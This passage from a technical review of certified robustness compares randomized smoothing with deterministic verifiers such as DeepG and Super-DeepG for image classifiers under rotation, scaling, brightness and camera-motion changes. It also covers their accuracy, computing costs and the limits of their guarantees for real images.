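with p^j in place of e^(−α/m). With p = 0.9 and 98% of the votes, the attacker can delete 30 words. Replacing words does more damage, because the new words stay in the copies unless the classifier happens to delete them. The same kind of argument then requires p_A − (1 − p^k) > ½ for k replaced words, which allows only six.

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 50 in a 500-word review, but only about one in a ten-word sentence. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate depend on the input and certifies robustness to changes measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. An attack can then change the rate as well as the words, so the randomly shortened copies of the original and attacked texts may have different distributions even when all the edited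 words are deleted. *AdaptDel* derives bounds that account for this without assuming how the rate depends on the input. It balances accuracy and robustness better than a fixed rate over a wider range of inputs.

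## What do the certificates cost, and how do deterministic verifiers compare?

A smoothed image classifier is usually less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinary network and takes far longer to run. The accuracy loss and the slowdown are both greatest for rotation and scaling of photographs, where the classifier has to vote on pictures with strong pixel noise. Deterministic verifiers work without a vote, but researchers have so far used them mainly on small networks.

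### How much noise to add

Li and colleagues trained and tested their ImageNet classifiers at three levels of pixel noise, for rotations of up to 30° and scaling of up to 30%. An ordinary network classifies 74.4% of the clean images correctly.

| Pixel noise σ | Rotation, clean accuracy | Rotation, certified | Scaling, clean accuracy | Scaling, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
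| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

Clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise grows, while certified accuracy rises and then falls, as it did for blur. Certified accuracy rises at first because more noise lowers the share of votes the certificate requires. If the bound on the gap between sampled angles is 0.5, the top class needs 97.7% of the votes with σ = 0.25, 84% with σ = 0.5 and 69% with σ = 1.

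Certified accuracy falls again because it counts only correctly classified pictures, and the noise reduces their number. Of the pictures that the rotation classifier got right, 18% had a certificate at σ = 0.25, 66% at σ = 0.5 and 62% at σ = 1. Beyond σ = 0.5, the lower requirement no longer helped, presumably because the votes also became less lopsided.

On CIFAR-10, the sampled angles are so close together that noise with σ = 0.05 is enough. Raising σ to 0.12 lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 72.2% and certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° from 63.6% to 59.0%.

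Too little noise can also make certification impossible. For contrast changes of up to 40% on CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.2 certified no pictures, while σ = 0.3 certified 82.4%. When the attacker lowers the contrast by 40%, the formula for contrast requires 99.9997% of the votes at σ = 0.2 and 99.92% at σ = 0.3. Even 100,000 unanimous votes are too few to prove that the share reaches 99.9997%.

### What a buyer of the guarantee gains and loses

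On ImageNet, the rotation classifier with σ = 0.5 is 28 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attacks it is barely more accurate, at 37.8% compared with 37.0%. Its main advantage is a proven minimum accuracy of 30.4%, which the ordinary network lacks.

That minimum is less useful for rotation than for a more complicated attack. An attacker who can only rotate has one number to choose, the angle, so a search from 100 starting angles probably comes close to the worst case. The ordinary network's true accuracy is therefore unlikely to be far below 37%.

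The smoothed classifier does better when the attacker has more options. The last column of the table below shows the share of pictures an attacker would have to alter for the smoothed classifier to be the more accurate of the two overall, assuming the attacks tried are the worst possible.

| Attack | Ordinary: clean, attacked | Smoothed: clean, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 88.6%, 21.4% | 82.6%, 69.2% | 11% |
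| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 74.4%, 37.0% | 46.2%, 37.8% | 97% |
| ImageNet, with brightness ±0.2 | 74.4%, 21.2% | 45.8%, 36.8% | 65% |
| ImageNet, with brightness ±0.2 and an ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 74.4%, 14.0% | 45.8%, 36.4% | 56% |

The tradeoff is worthwhile on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it makes sense only for someone who expects attacks on most images or needs a proof for its own sake.

Some protection remains beyond the stated range. When Li and colleagues widened the rotation range on ImageNet from 30° to 45°, with brightness changes of up to 0.2, certified accuracy fell from 26.8% to 21.8%. The drop was larger for contrast, where widening the range from 40% to 50%, with brightness changes of up to 0.4, lowered certified accuracy from 61.4% to 45.0%.

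### Computing time

Li and colleagues measured the average time to certify one picture on a machine with a single Tesla T4 graphics processor.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 s | 45 s |
| Blur | 31 s | 46 s |
| Translation | 39 s | 162 s |
| Contrast and brightness | 45 s | 326 s |
| Scaling ±30% | 42 s | 1,201 s |
| Rotation ±30° | 141 s | 2,358 s |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness and an ℓ2 change | 520 s | 3,464 s |

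Certifying rotation for the 500 ImageNet test pictures would take this machine almost two weeks, at 39 minutes per picture. For a distributional guarantee, a developer has to do this only once, before deploying the classifier.

The certificate describes the majority vote, so the classifier must take a vote on every picture, even when nobody asks for a radius. A vote over 1,000 copies of a picture takes 1,000 network calls, while ordinary prediction takes one.

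### How a deterministic verifier bounds a rotation

A deterministic verifier for rotation, like those for warps and point clouds, computes bounds that contain every image the rotation can produce, then proves that the network gives all of them the same label.

The simplest bounds are the lowest and highest values each pixel takes over the whole range of angles. These separate ranges also include a huge number of images that no rotation can produce, because a single angle determines all the pixels at once. DeepG, the verifier that Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead bounds each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the angle, so the bounds for all pixels depend on the same angle.

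In a worked example, DeepG bounds the value of one pixel as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). At five sampled angles between 0.1 and 0.7, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. DeepG picks the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which is the closest to these five values on average among lines that never exceed them. The true value could still dip below this line between samples. Using a limit on how fast the value can change, DeepG shows that it dips by at most 0.10, and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range. At 0.1 radians, this bound is 0.88, while a constant lower bound for the whole range could be no higher than 0.44.

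The verifier then passes the lines through the network and checks that the correct class always scores highest. Lines fit a short range of angles better than a long one, so DeepG splits the range and verifies each piece separately.

Mohapatra and colleagues' verifier, Semantify-NN, puts extra layers in front of the network to carry out the transformation, so the verifier's input is the angle. It bounds each step of the rotation separately, so small errors accumulate, and the bounds are looser than DeepG's. They published average certified angles instead of certified accuracies, which makes comparison awkward. On MNIST the average was 46.24°, so at most 92.48% of digits can have had a certificate for 50°, because a larger share would have raised the average. Li and colleagues certified 97.4% for that range.

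### DeepG's two figures on CIFAR-10

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list DeepG's certified accuracy as 62.5%, while Alfarra and colleagues' table for DeformRS gives 87.8%. The higher figure matches the original DeepG paper, in which Balunović and colleagues first excluded every picture that the network misclassified without a rotation. Multiplying 87.8% by the network's clean accuracy of 71.2% gives 62.5%.

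In a later rerun on 100 test pictures, the network classified 74 correctly and DeepG certified 65 of those, or 87.8%. The figure comparable with other certified accuracies is therefore 62.5% or 65%. DeformRS certified 91.8%, so its lead is much larger than Alfarra and colleagues' table suggests, although that result covers a different attacker.

DeepG's bounds were also nearly as tight as they could be in this test. Attacks fooled the network on 10.8% of the correctly classified pictures, so only 1.4% remained undecided. A better verifier could therefore have raised the certified share by at most 1.4 percentage points, and any larger gain would have required a more robust network.

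### Training for the verifier, and faster bounds

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained such networks. At each training step, they picked a random angle, took a narrow interval around it, and calculated a lowest and highest value for every pixel over that interval. They passed these ranges through the network and penalised the worst score that could result. This required a very fast verifier, so they replaced DeepG's lines with plain ranges that a graphics processor can compute in bulk.

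For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, they certified 94.2% of digits in 0.5 milliseconds each, while DeepG certified 86% on a conventionally trained network and took 19 seconds per digit. On CIFAR-10, their training helped most with combined changes, raising certified accuracy from 39% to 51% for rotation by up to 2° with shear of up to 2%.

They also certified a network that predicts a steering angle from a road scene against image rotations of up to 2°. With ordinary training, the verifier could prove only that the predicted angle lay in a range 180° wide, which is uninformative. After training with the verifier, the range averaged 5.4°, and the network's ordinary error fell slightly, from 6.1° to 5.4°.

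*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which uses the same kind of lines as DeepG but computes them on a graphics processor. DeepG finds its lines with a linear-programming solver and corrects them by repeatedly splitting the range of angles. Super-DeepG instead compares a short list of candidate lines through the sampled points, then corrects the best one in a single pass over equal pieces of that range.

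On the CIFAR-10 test, Super-DeepG certified the same 65 images as DeepG, taking 1.9 seconds per image compared with DeepG's 2,390. Much of that gap comes from the machine and the settings, since Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds for DeepG on the same task. Super-DeepG is still about 40 times as fast as that.

A faster verifier can also be more precise, because it has time to split the range of rotations into shorter pieces. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86 of 100 digits with 6° pieces. With 1° pieces, it certified all 98 digits that the network classified correctly.

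Yang and colleagues' plain ranges need far shorter pieces and work well only on networks trained for them. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' verifier on the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, it never certified more than 23% of pictures, however finely they cut the range.

### Smoothing and verification side by side

Rotation by up to 10° on CIFAR-10 allows the fairest comparison of randomized smoothing and deterministic verifiers, because researchers have tried both on it with suitably trained networks, but the running times come from different machines.

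| Method | Network | Test pictures | Clean | Certified | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Li and colleagues | 110 layers | 500 | 83.2% | 70.6% | 53 s |
| DeepG | 5 layers | 100 | 74% | 65% | 78 s |
| Super-DeepG | same as DeepG | 100 | 74% | 65% | 1.9 s |
| Yang and colleagues | same design, trained for the verifier | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.5 s |

Smoothing modestly outperforms the verifier from Yang and colleagues. Its lead over DeepG could be chance, since 100 test images leave a margin of error of about nine points. The verifiers do nearly as well with a far smaller network, which needs one call per prediction and never abstains. These advantages may matter more than a few points of accuracy for a system that has to answer many times a second.

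Smoothing certifies far more pictures on harder tasks. For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% with smoothing and 10.6% with DeepG, which they allowed about 1,000 seconds per picture. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because they ran DeepG on the networks that came with its code, and Balunović and colleagues had tested their networks only up to 10°. Smoothing has also been used to certify a much wider range of scaling. Li and colleagues certified 58.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures for scaling of up to 30%, while Super-DeepG certified 75% for scaling of up to 1%.

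Network size is the main obstacle for verifiers, because they have to calculate bounds through every layer and each layer makes the bounds looser. Balunović and colleagues applied DeepG to some larger networks, but the hardest classification task in these verification studies is Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On a network that classifies 59% of clean images correctly, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, 36% for scaling of up to 2% and 48% for shear of up to 2%. On full ImageNet, Li and colleagues' smoothing certified 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° with a 50-layer network. Researchers are still extending verifiers to new transformations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, the changes of perspective that a flat surface undergoes when a camera moves.

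Yang and colleagues also prefer verifiers because, they argue, 99.9% confidence means one false certificate per thousand pictures on average, which is unacceptable in a self-driving car. That overstates the risk, because sampling error can cause a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time, and never for a picture whose true vote share is high enough. When all the votes agree, lowering the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many votes for the same bound. But no number of votes brings the failure probability to zero, so a regulator that demands certainty would need a verifier.

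### Progress on pixel noise

The main limit on certified rotation for photographs is how well the classifier handles pixel noise, so any progress there should help. One approach is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before an ordinary network labels it.

Li and colleagues' proof for rotation still holds when a diffusion model denoises the pictures first, because the diffusion model and the network together count as the base classifier, and the bound on the gap between sampled angles doesn't depend on the classifier. If denoising raised clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 46% to 60%, say, and the same two thirds of correctly classified pictures were certified, certified accuracy would rise from 30% to about 39%. Fischer and colleagues' double vote should improve in the same way, because its inner vote is also over pixel noise. Methods that add noise only to the transformation's parameter,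 such as those for blur and brightness, have no pixel noise to remove.

Nobody appears to have published this test for rotation or scaling. The gain could be smaller because the diffusion model would have to clean rotated pictures with blacked-out corners, which it may never have seen in training, and because running it on every copy would add to a certification time that is already 39 minutes per picture.

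Another approach chooses the amount of noise separately for each input. It suits rotation in principle, because pictures with little contrast near the edge change less between sampled angles and so could need less noise. But as with *AdaptDel*'s deletion rate for text, an attacker who alters the picture may also alter the amount of noise. A proof for rotation would have to bound how much the noise level can differ between a sampled picture and a nearby picture made by the attacker. Nobody appears to have published such a proof.

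## How much of the guarantee holds for real images?

How much of a guarantee holds for a real image depends on how the image was made and stored, and on what the attacker can do. A certificate for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 covers images whose pixel values keep full precision and may go below 0 or above 1, but saving an image to an ordinary file rounds the values and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. A rotation certificate covers images rotated by software, but not photographs taken with a tilted camera.

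### Clipping, rounding and edges

A picture's brightness can shift by 0.4 in either direction without clipping only if all its pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out nearly every photograph. Mohapatra and colleagues' verifier, Semantify-NN, clips the values after changing the brightness, so its guarantee covers pictures that a screen can show. Li and colleagues leave clipping out and suggest including it by adding the two clipping thresholds to the parameters. Their proof would then need more work, because it requires a reversible resolving function, and once the attacker has clipped a picture, the classifier can only clip it further.

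For brightness changes alone, rounding allows a simpler check. If a picture has 256 levels per colour, adding any constant and rounding the result moves every value by the same whole number of levels. Only 205 such shifts exist between −0.4 and 0.4, so a computer can produce all the resulting files, clipping included, and run the network on each. This takes 205 network calls instead of 100,000 and has no sampling error. The guarantee covers only the clean picture, because nobody can restore clipped values in a picture that is already brightened.

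This shortcut doesn't work for rotation, because each pixel changes by a different amount. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, which adds up to an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues' test for rotation can treat this as an extra pixel change, but it then requires a larger share of votes. If the ℓ2 gap between sampled angles is 0.5 on ImageNet and the noise has σ = 0.5, the required share rises from 84% to 99.4%.

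On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05, 10,000 votes can support a radius of at most 0.15. The average gap of 0.05 plus 0.11 for rounding exceeds that limit, so the certified accuracy of 70.6% for rotations of up to 10° doesn't automatically apply to pictures saved as ordinary files. With σ = 0.12, the top class would need 91% of the votes, which is feasible, but certified accuracy was only about 60%. A sharper proof might avoid much of this loss, since rotating by two almost equal angles gives most pixels the same rounded value.

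The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually keep about seven significant digits, so they round the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the last digits of the result can contain information about the original value. A base classifier built to read those digits could tell x from x + δ even when the distributions of their noisy copies overlap almost completely, and the bound on the vote would fail. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

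The circular vignette makes the rotation certificate independent of what appears in the corners of the image. The translation certificate, however, assumes that a mirror image fills the gap left by a shift. A panning camera brings in new scenery instead. A black border as wide as the largest shift would hide that scenery. It would leave 83% of an ImageNet picture visible for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but only a window of 24 by 24 pixels for shifts of up to 100 pixels.

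### When the camera moves

Rolling a camera about the axis of its lens is the movement closest to a software rotation, but the two pictures still differ in fine detail because the sensor records the scene afresh while software averages neighbouring pixels. Other movements match the formulas less closely. If a camera with a focal length of 200 pixels moves 5 centimetres sideways, a chair one metre away shifts by 10 pixels in the picture and a wall three metres away by 3.3, so part of the wall comes into view on one side of the chair and part disappears on the other. Lighting, reflections and focus may also change.

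Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, put the noise on the camera's position and direction. They start from a dense 3D scan of the whole scene, in which every point has a colour. If the camera turns by a rotation R and moves by t, a point P appears in the picture at

K R⁻¹(P − t)/D,

where K is a matrix that contains the focal length and the centre of the picture, and D is the point's depth, the third coordinate of R⁻¹(P − t). Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that lands in it, so near objects hide those behind them.

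The classifier votes on views from randomly displaced cameras. Two moves along the same axis equal one move by the total distance, and every view comes straight from the scene, so no image is resampled twice. The usual Gaussian formula then gives a radius in metres or degrees. The theorem also adds the parameters when the camera both moves and turns about a fixed axis. This is doubtful, because turning the camera changes the direction of its next forward move. The experiments avoid this problem by testing one kind of movement at a time.

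The tests used MetaRoom, a simulated room with one of 20 objects on a small table. The table below gives results for a 50-layer network on 120 test views, with 1,000 votes per view. The last two columns show accuracy when the camera was moved to 100 positions within the range.

| Movement | Range | Certified | Smoothed, 100 positions | Same network, no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or back | ±10 cm | 81.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
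| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 89.2% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% |

These figures are high for guarantees, but each is based on 120 views and has a margin of error of up to eight points. They also depend on a scan of the entire room, which Hu, Liu and colleagues admit may be hard to obtain. Their model gives a point the same colour from every position, so it leaves out reflections, exposure and focus.

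Another test used a real camera on a robot arm, with six objects and 114 test pictures. The classifier combined 10 views by voting. When the camera moved by up to 1.25 cm or turned by up to 2.5°, voting raised accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, or four pictures.

This test did not certify any predictions. At the 99% confidence level used in the simulation, 10 unanimous votes support a radius of only 0.2 cm. Certifying 1.25 cm with the same noise would take at least 200 views for each prediction.

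### Certifying camera motion from a single photograph

Smoothing over camera motion directly would require hundreds of camera movements each time a robot needs to recognise an object, which it can't do. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement by adding noise to the pixels of one photograph. As in Li and colleagues' method for rotation, the proof uses sampled views, here from many camera positions, and needs a bound on the pixel distance between them.

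In this projection model, a pixel keeps the same colour until a different point of the scan projects onto it. Hu, Liu and colleagues find the shortest movement over which any point keeps its pixel and place the samples no further apart than that. At any position between two neighbouring samples, each pixel then has the colour it has in one of them. The squared pixel distances from the image at that position to the two samples therefore add up to the squared pixel distance between the samples, so the smaller is at most half of that total. The label is safe if the certified pixel radius exceeds 1/√2 times the largest pixel distance between neighbouring samples.

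Pixel noise gave much lower certified accuracy than noise on the camera's position. For movements of up to 1 cm forwards or back, it certified 22.3% of the views, or 39.2% when a diffusion model cleaned the noisy copies, compared with 49.1% for camera noise. Hu, Liu and colleagues measure the saving by the number of projected views, about 3,500 instead of 10,000. But each of the 3,500 views needs its own vote over noisy copies, so with 10,000 copies per view the network may have to run 35 million times. The advantage is that this work happens before the robot is in use.

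Hu, Liu and colleagues also give a version that needs only one depth image instead of a full scan. It assumes that any point missing from this image always appears within distance δ of a visible point and lies behind it. Their formula gives a usable spacing between samples only if δ is less than half a pixel. This version therefore works only if movement uncovers no gaps a pixel wide or wider, which rules out most scenes where one object stands well in front of another. They list this assumption among the method's limitations, along with the simplified projection and the lack of real-world validation.

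Deterministic verifiers avoid sampling error but handle much smaller movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* proposes them because even rare false certificates may be unacceptable where safety is at stake. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a MetaRoom benchmark with images of only 32 by 56 pixels and movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range of values, which is the loosest kind of bound.

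A flat scene needs no scan, because a formula links the camera's position to every pixel. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses such a formula to bound the pixel values, and applies these bounds to a network that classifies runways. The test exposed weaknesses to camera motion, and the paper describes robustness to such motion in general as an open problem.

### Corruptions that no certificate covers

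Fog and snow have no simple parameter, but researchers can still test a certified classifier on them. Li and colleagues tested the classifier they had certified for blur, translation, brightness and contrast on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply corruptions such as fog, noise and JPEG compression to the usual test pictures. They used 19 corruptions at the highest of five severity levels, with 500 pictures for each. They compared the classifier with an ordinary network and with one trained using AugMix, which improves robustness to corruptions but offers no guarantee.

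Their training included four of the 19 corruptions (brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise), so the table also gives averages over the other 15.

| Benchmark | Corruptions | Ordinary network | AugMix | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | all 19 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| | 15 not used in training | 56.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-C | all 19 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
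| | 15 not used in training | 18.0% | 26.3% | 22.0% |

Without those four corruptions, the lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C shrinks to less than a point, which is within sampling error. On ImageNet-C, the average combines very different results for different corruptions. The classifier labelled 55.6% of pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary network, but it did worse in fog (18.0% against 24.0%) and with oversaturated colours (25.8% against 41.6%). Training on blurred pictures probably taught it to classify pictures without fine detail, which helps with pixelation but not with fog.

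The certified network also did worse than the ordinary one on brightened pictures, although its certificate covered changes in brightness. On ImageNet-C, it labelled 35.8% of these pictures correctly, while the ordinary network labelled 56.8% correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the corruption was too severe, since even people found some of the pictures hard to recognise. Severity can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network still labelled more than half of them correctly.

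These accuracies are measurements, not guarantees, and they can fall below the certified accuracy without contradicting it. The ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 32.8% against a set of transformations that included contrast changes of up to 20%, but it classified only 5.0% of the pictures correctly under the benchmark's contrast corruption. That corruption must therefore lie far outside the certified range.

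For ranges wider than the planned one, only part of the accuracy measured under attack is proven. Widening the contrast range on ImageNet to 50% lowered certified accuracy to 45.0%, but the smoothed classifier still got 67.6% of pictures right under attack. The 22.6-point difference is not guaranteed, and relies on the attacks that Li and colleagues tried being close to the worst possible. Raising the maximum scaling from 30% to 50%, with brightness changes of up to 0.3, lowered accuracy under attack from 36.0% to 26.6% and certified accuracy from 23.4% to 11.6%.

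### Transformations drawn at random

A guarantee against the worst angle may be stricter than necessary when nobody chooses the angle, as with a camera on a shaking pole. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds the probability that a randomly drawn transformation changes the label. The method works with an ordinary network, without a vote at prediction time. It also doesn't require successive transformations to add up, so it can handle black padding and shifts by fractions of a pixel.

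Let d be half the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities on the original picture, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The label can change only if Z is at least d. For any positive number t, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]/e^(td).

Pautov and colleagues estimate the average of e^(tZ) from 200 transformed copies and choose the t that gives the lowest bound. Because the estimate could be too low, they repeat the procedure 30 times, take the highest result and divide it by 0.9.

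This correction works only if e^(tZ) doesn't vary too much. If its standard deviation is about equal to its mean, as Pautov and colleagues assume, the final bound is practically never too low. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, their formula allows a 55% chance that the bound is too low. Such variation is likely when a few rare angles do great damage, which are the angles a user most needs to know about. If one angle in 10,000 fools the network, a random sample of 6,000 angles will miss it more often than not.

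Counting failures needs no such assumption. If none of the 6,000 copies changes the label, a binomial bound shows with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.12% of random transformations change it. That may be good enough for the shaking pole if the random angles in the test resemble the real ones, but it gives little protection against an attacker. With a failure rate of 0.01% over rotations of up to 10°, the angles that change the label have a total width of 0.002°, and an attacker who can search needs to find only one of them.

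### Guarantees that hold on average over pictures

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still assumes a worst-case attacker but gives up the guarantee for each picture. It replaces the slow certificate with a fast check, which could be as simple as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. At most a set share of future pictures, such as 5%, may pass the check with a label that an attack has changed.

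The threshold is chosen using clean, unlabelled pictures with random noise added, and smoothing limits how much an attack can raise the error rate. For pixel changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.14 and noise with σ = 0.5, setting the threshold for an error rate of 2.7% without an attack keeps the rate at or below 5% under attack.

On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of pictures at this radius with 2,000 network calls each. The faster check approved 56.1% with 51 calls, 50 of them to find the majority label, and its measured error rate was 2.3%. Running the full certification on the pictures it rejected raised the approved share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 calls. The experiment concerned pixel noise, but the argument relies only on a smoothing bound, so in principle it should also work for brightness shifts.

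An average error rate of 5% can hide errors concentrated in one group of pictures. If 2% of the pictures come from one badly placed camera, the check could wrongly approve all of them and still meet its target. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for each class or subgroup, and that the error rate can exceed the target for a particular set of calibration pictures. The clean pictures in use must also come from the same source as the calibration pictures, so the guarantee no longer holds if the weather or the camera changes.

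### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, mainly because a successfully attacked picture can also have a certificate, so a certificate can't show whether someone has altered the picture. Altered pictures may tend to have smaller radii, because attackers usually stop soon after crossing the boundary between classes, but no theorem guarantees this.

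Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can learn from a radius of 10° not to waste time on smaller rotations. They therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. More broadly, they worry that an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other defences.

The defenders reply that a user doesn't need to know whether a picture has been altered. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that if the certificate on the received picture is large enough, no alteration within the stated limit changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified limit, but point out that the label shared by the original and altered pictures may still be wrong.

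The reply is correct, but it depends on having a reason to expect the transformation to stay within the limit. A bracket that prevents a camera from tilting more than 5° gives such a reason. An attacker with an image editor, however, can exceed the limit or use a type of transformation that the certificate doesn't cover.

The reply also requires an individual guarantee, which several certificates for transformations don't provide. Clipping removes this guarantee for brightness changes, and resampling removes it for Li and colleagues' rotation certificate. Adding noise to the camera's position provides one if the scene stays still, because moving the camera back restores the original view. The robot can take its extra photographs around the camera's current position without knowing how far someone has moved the camera.
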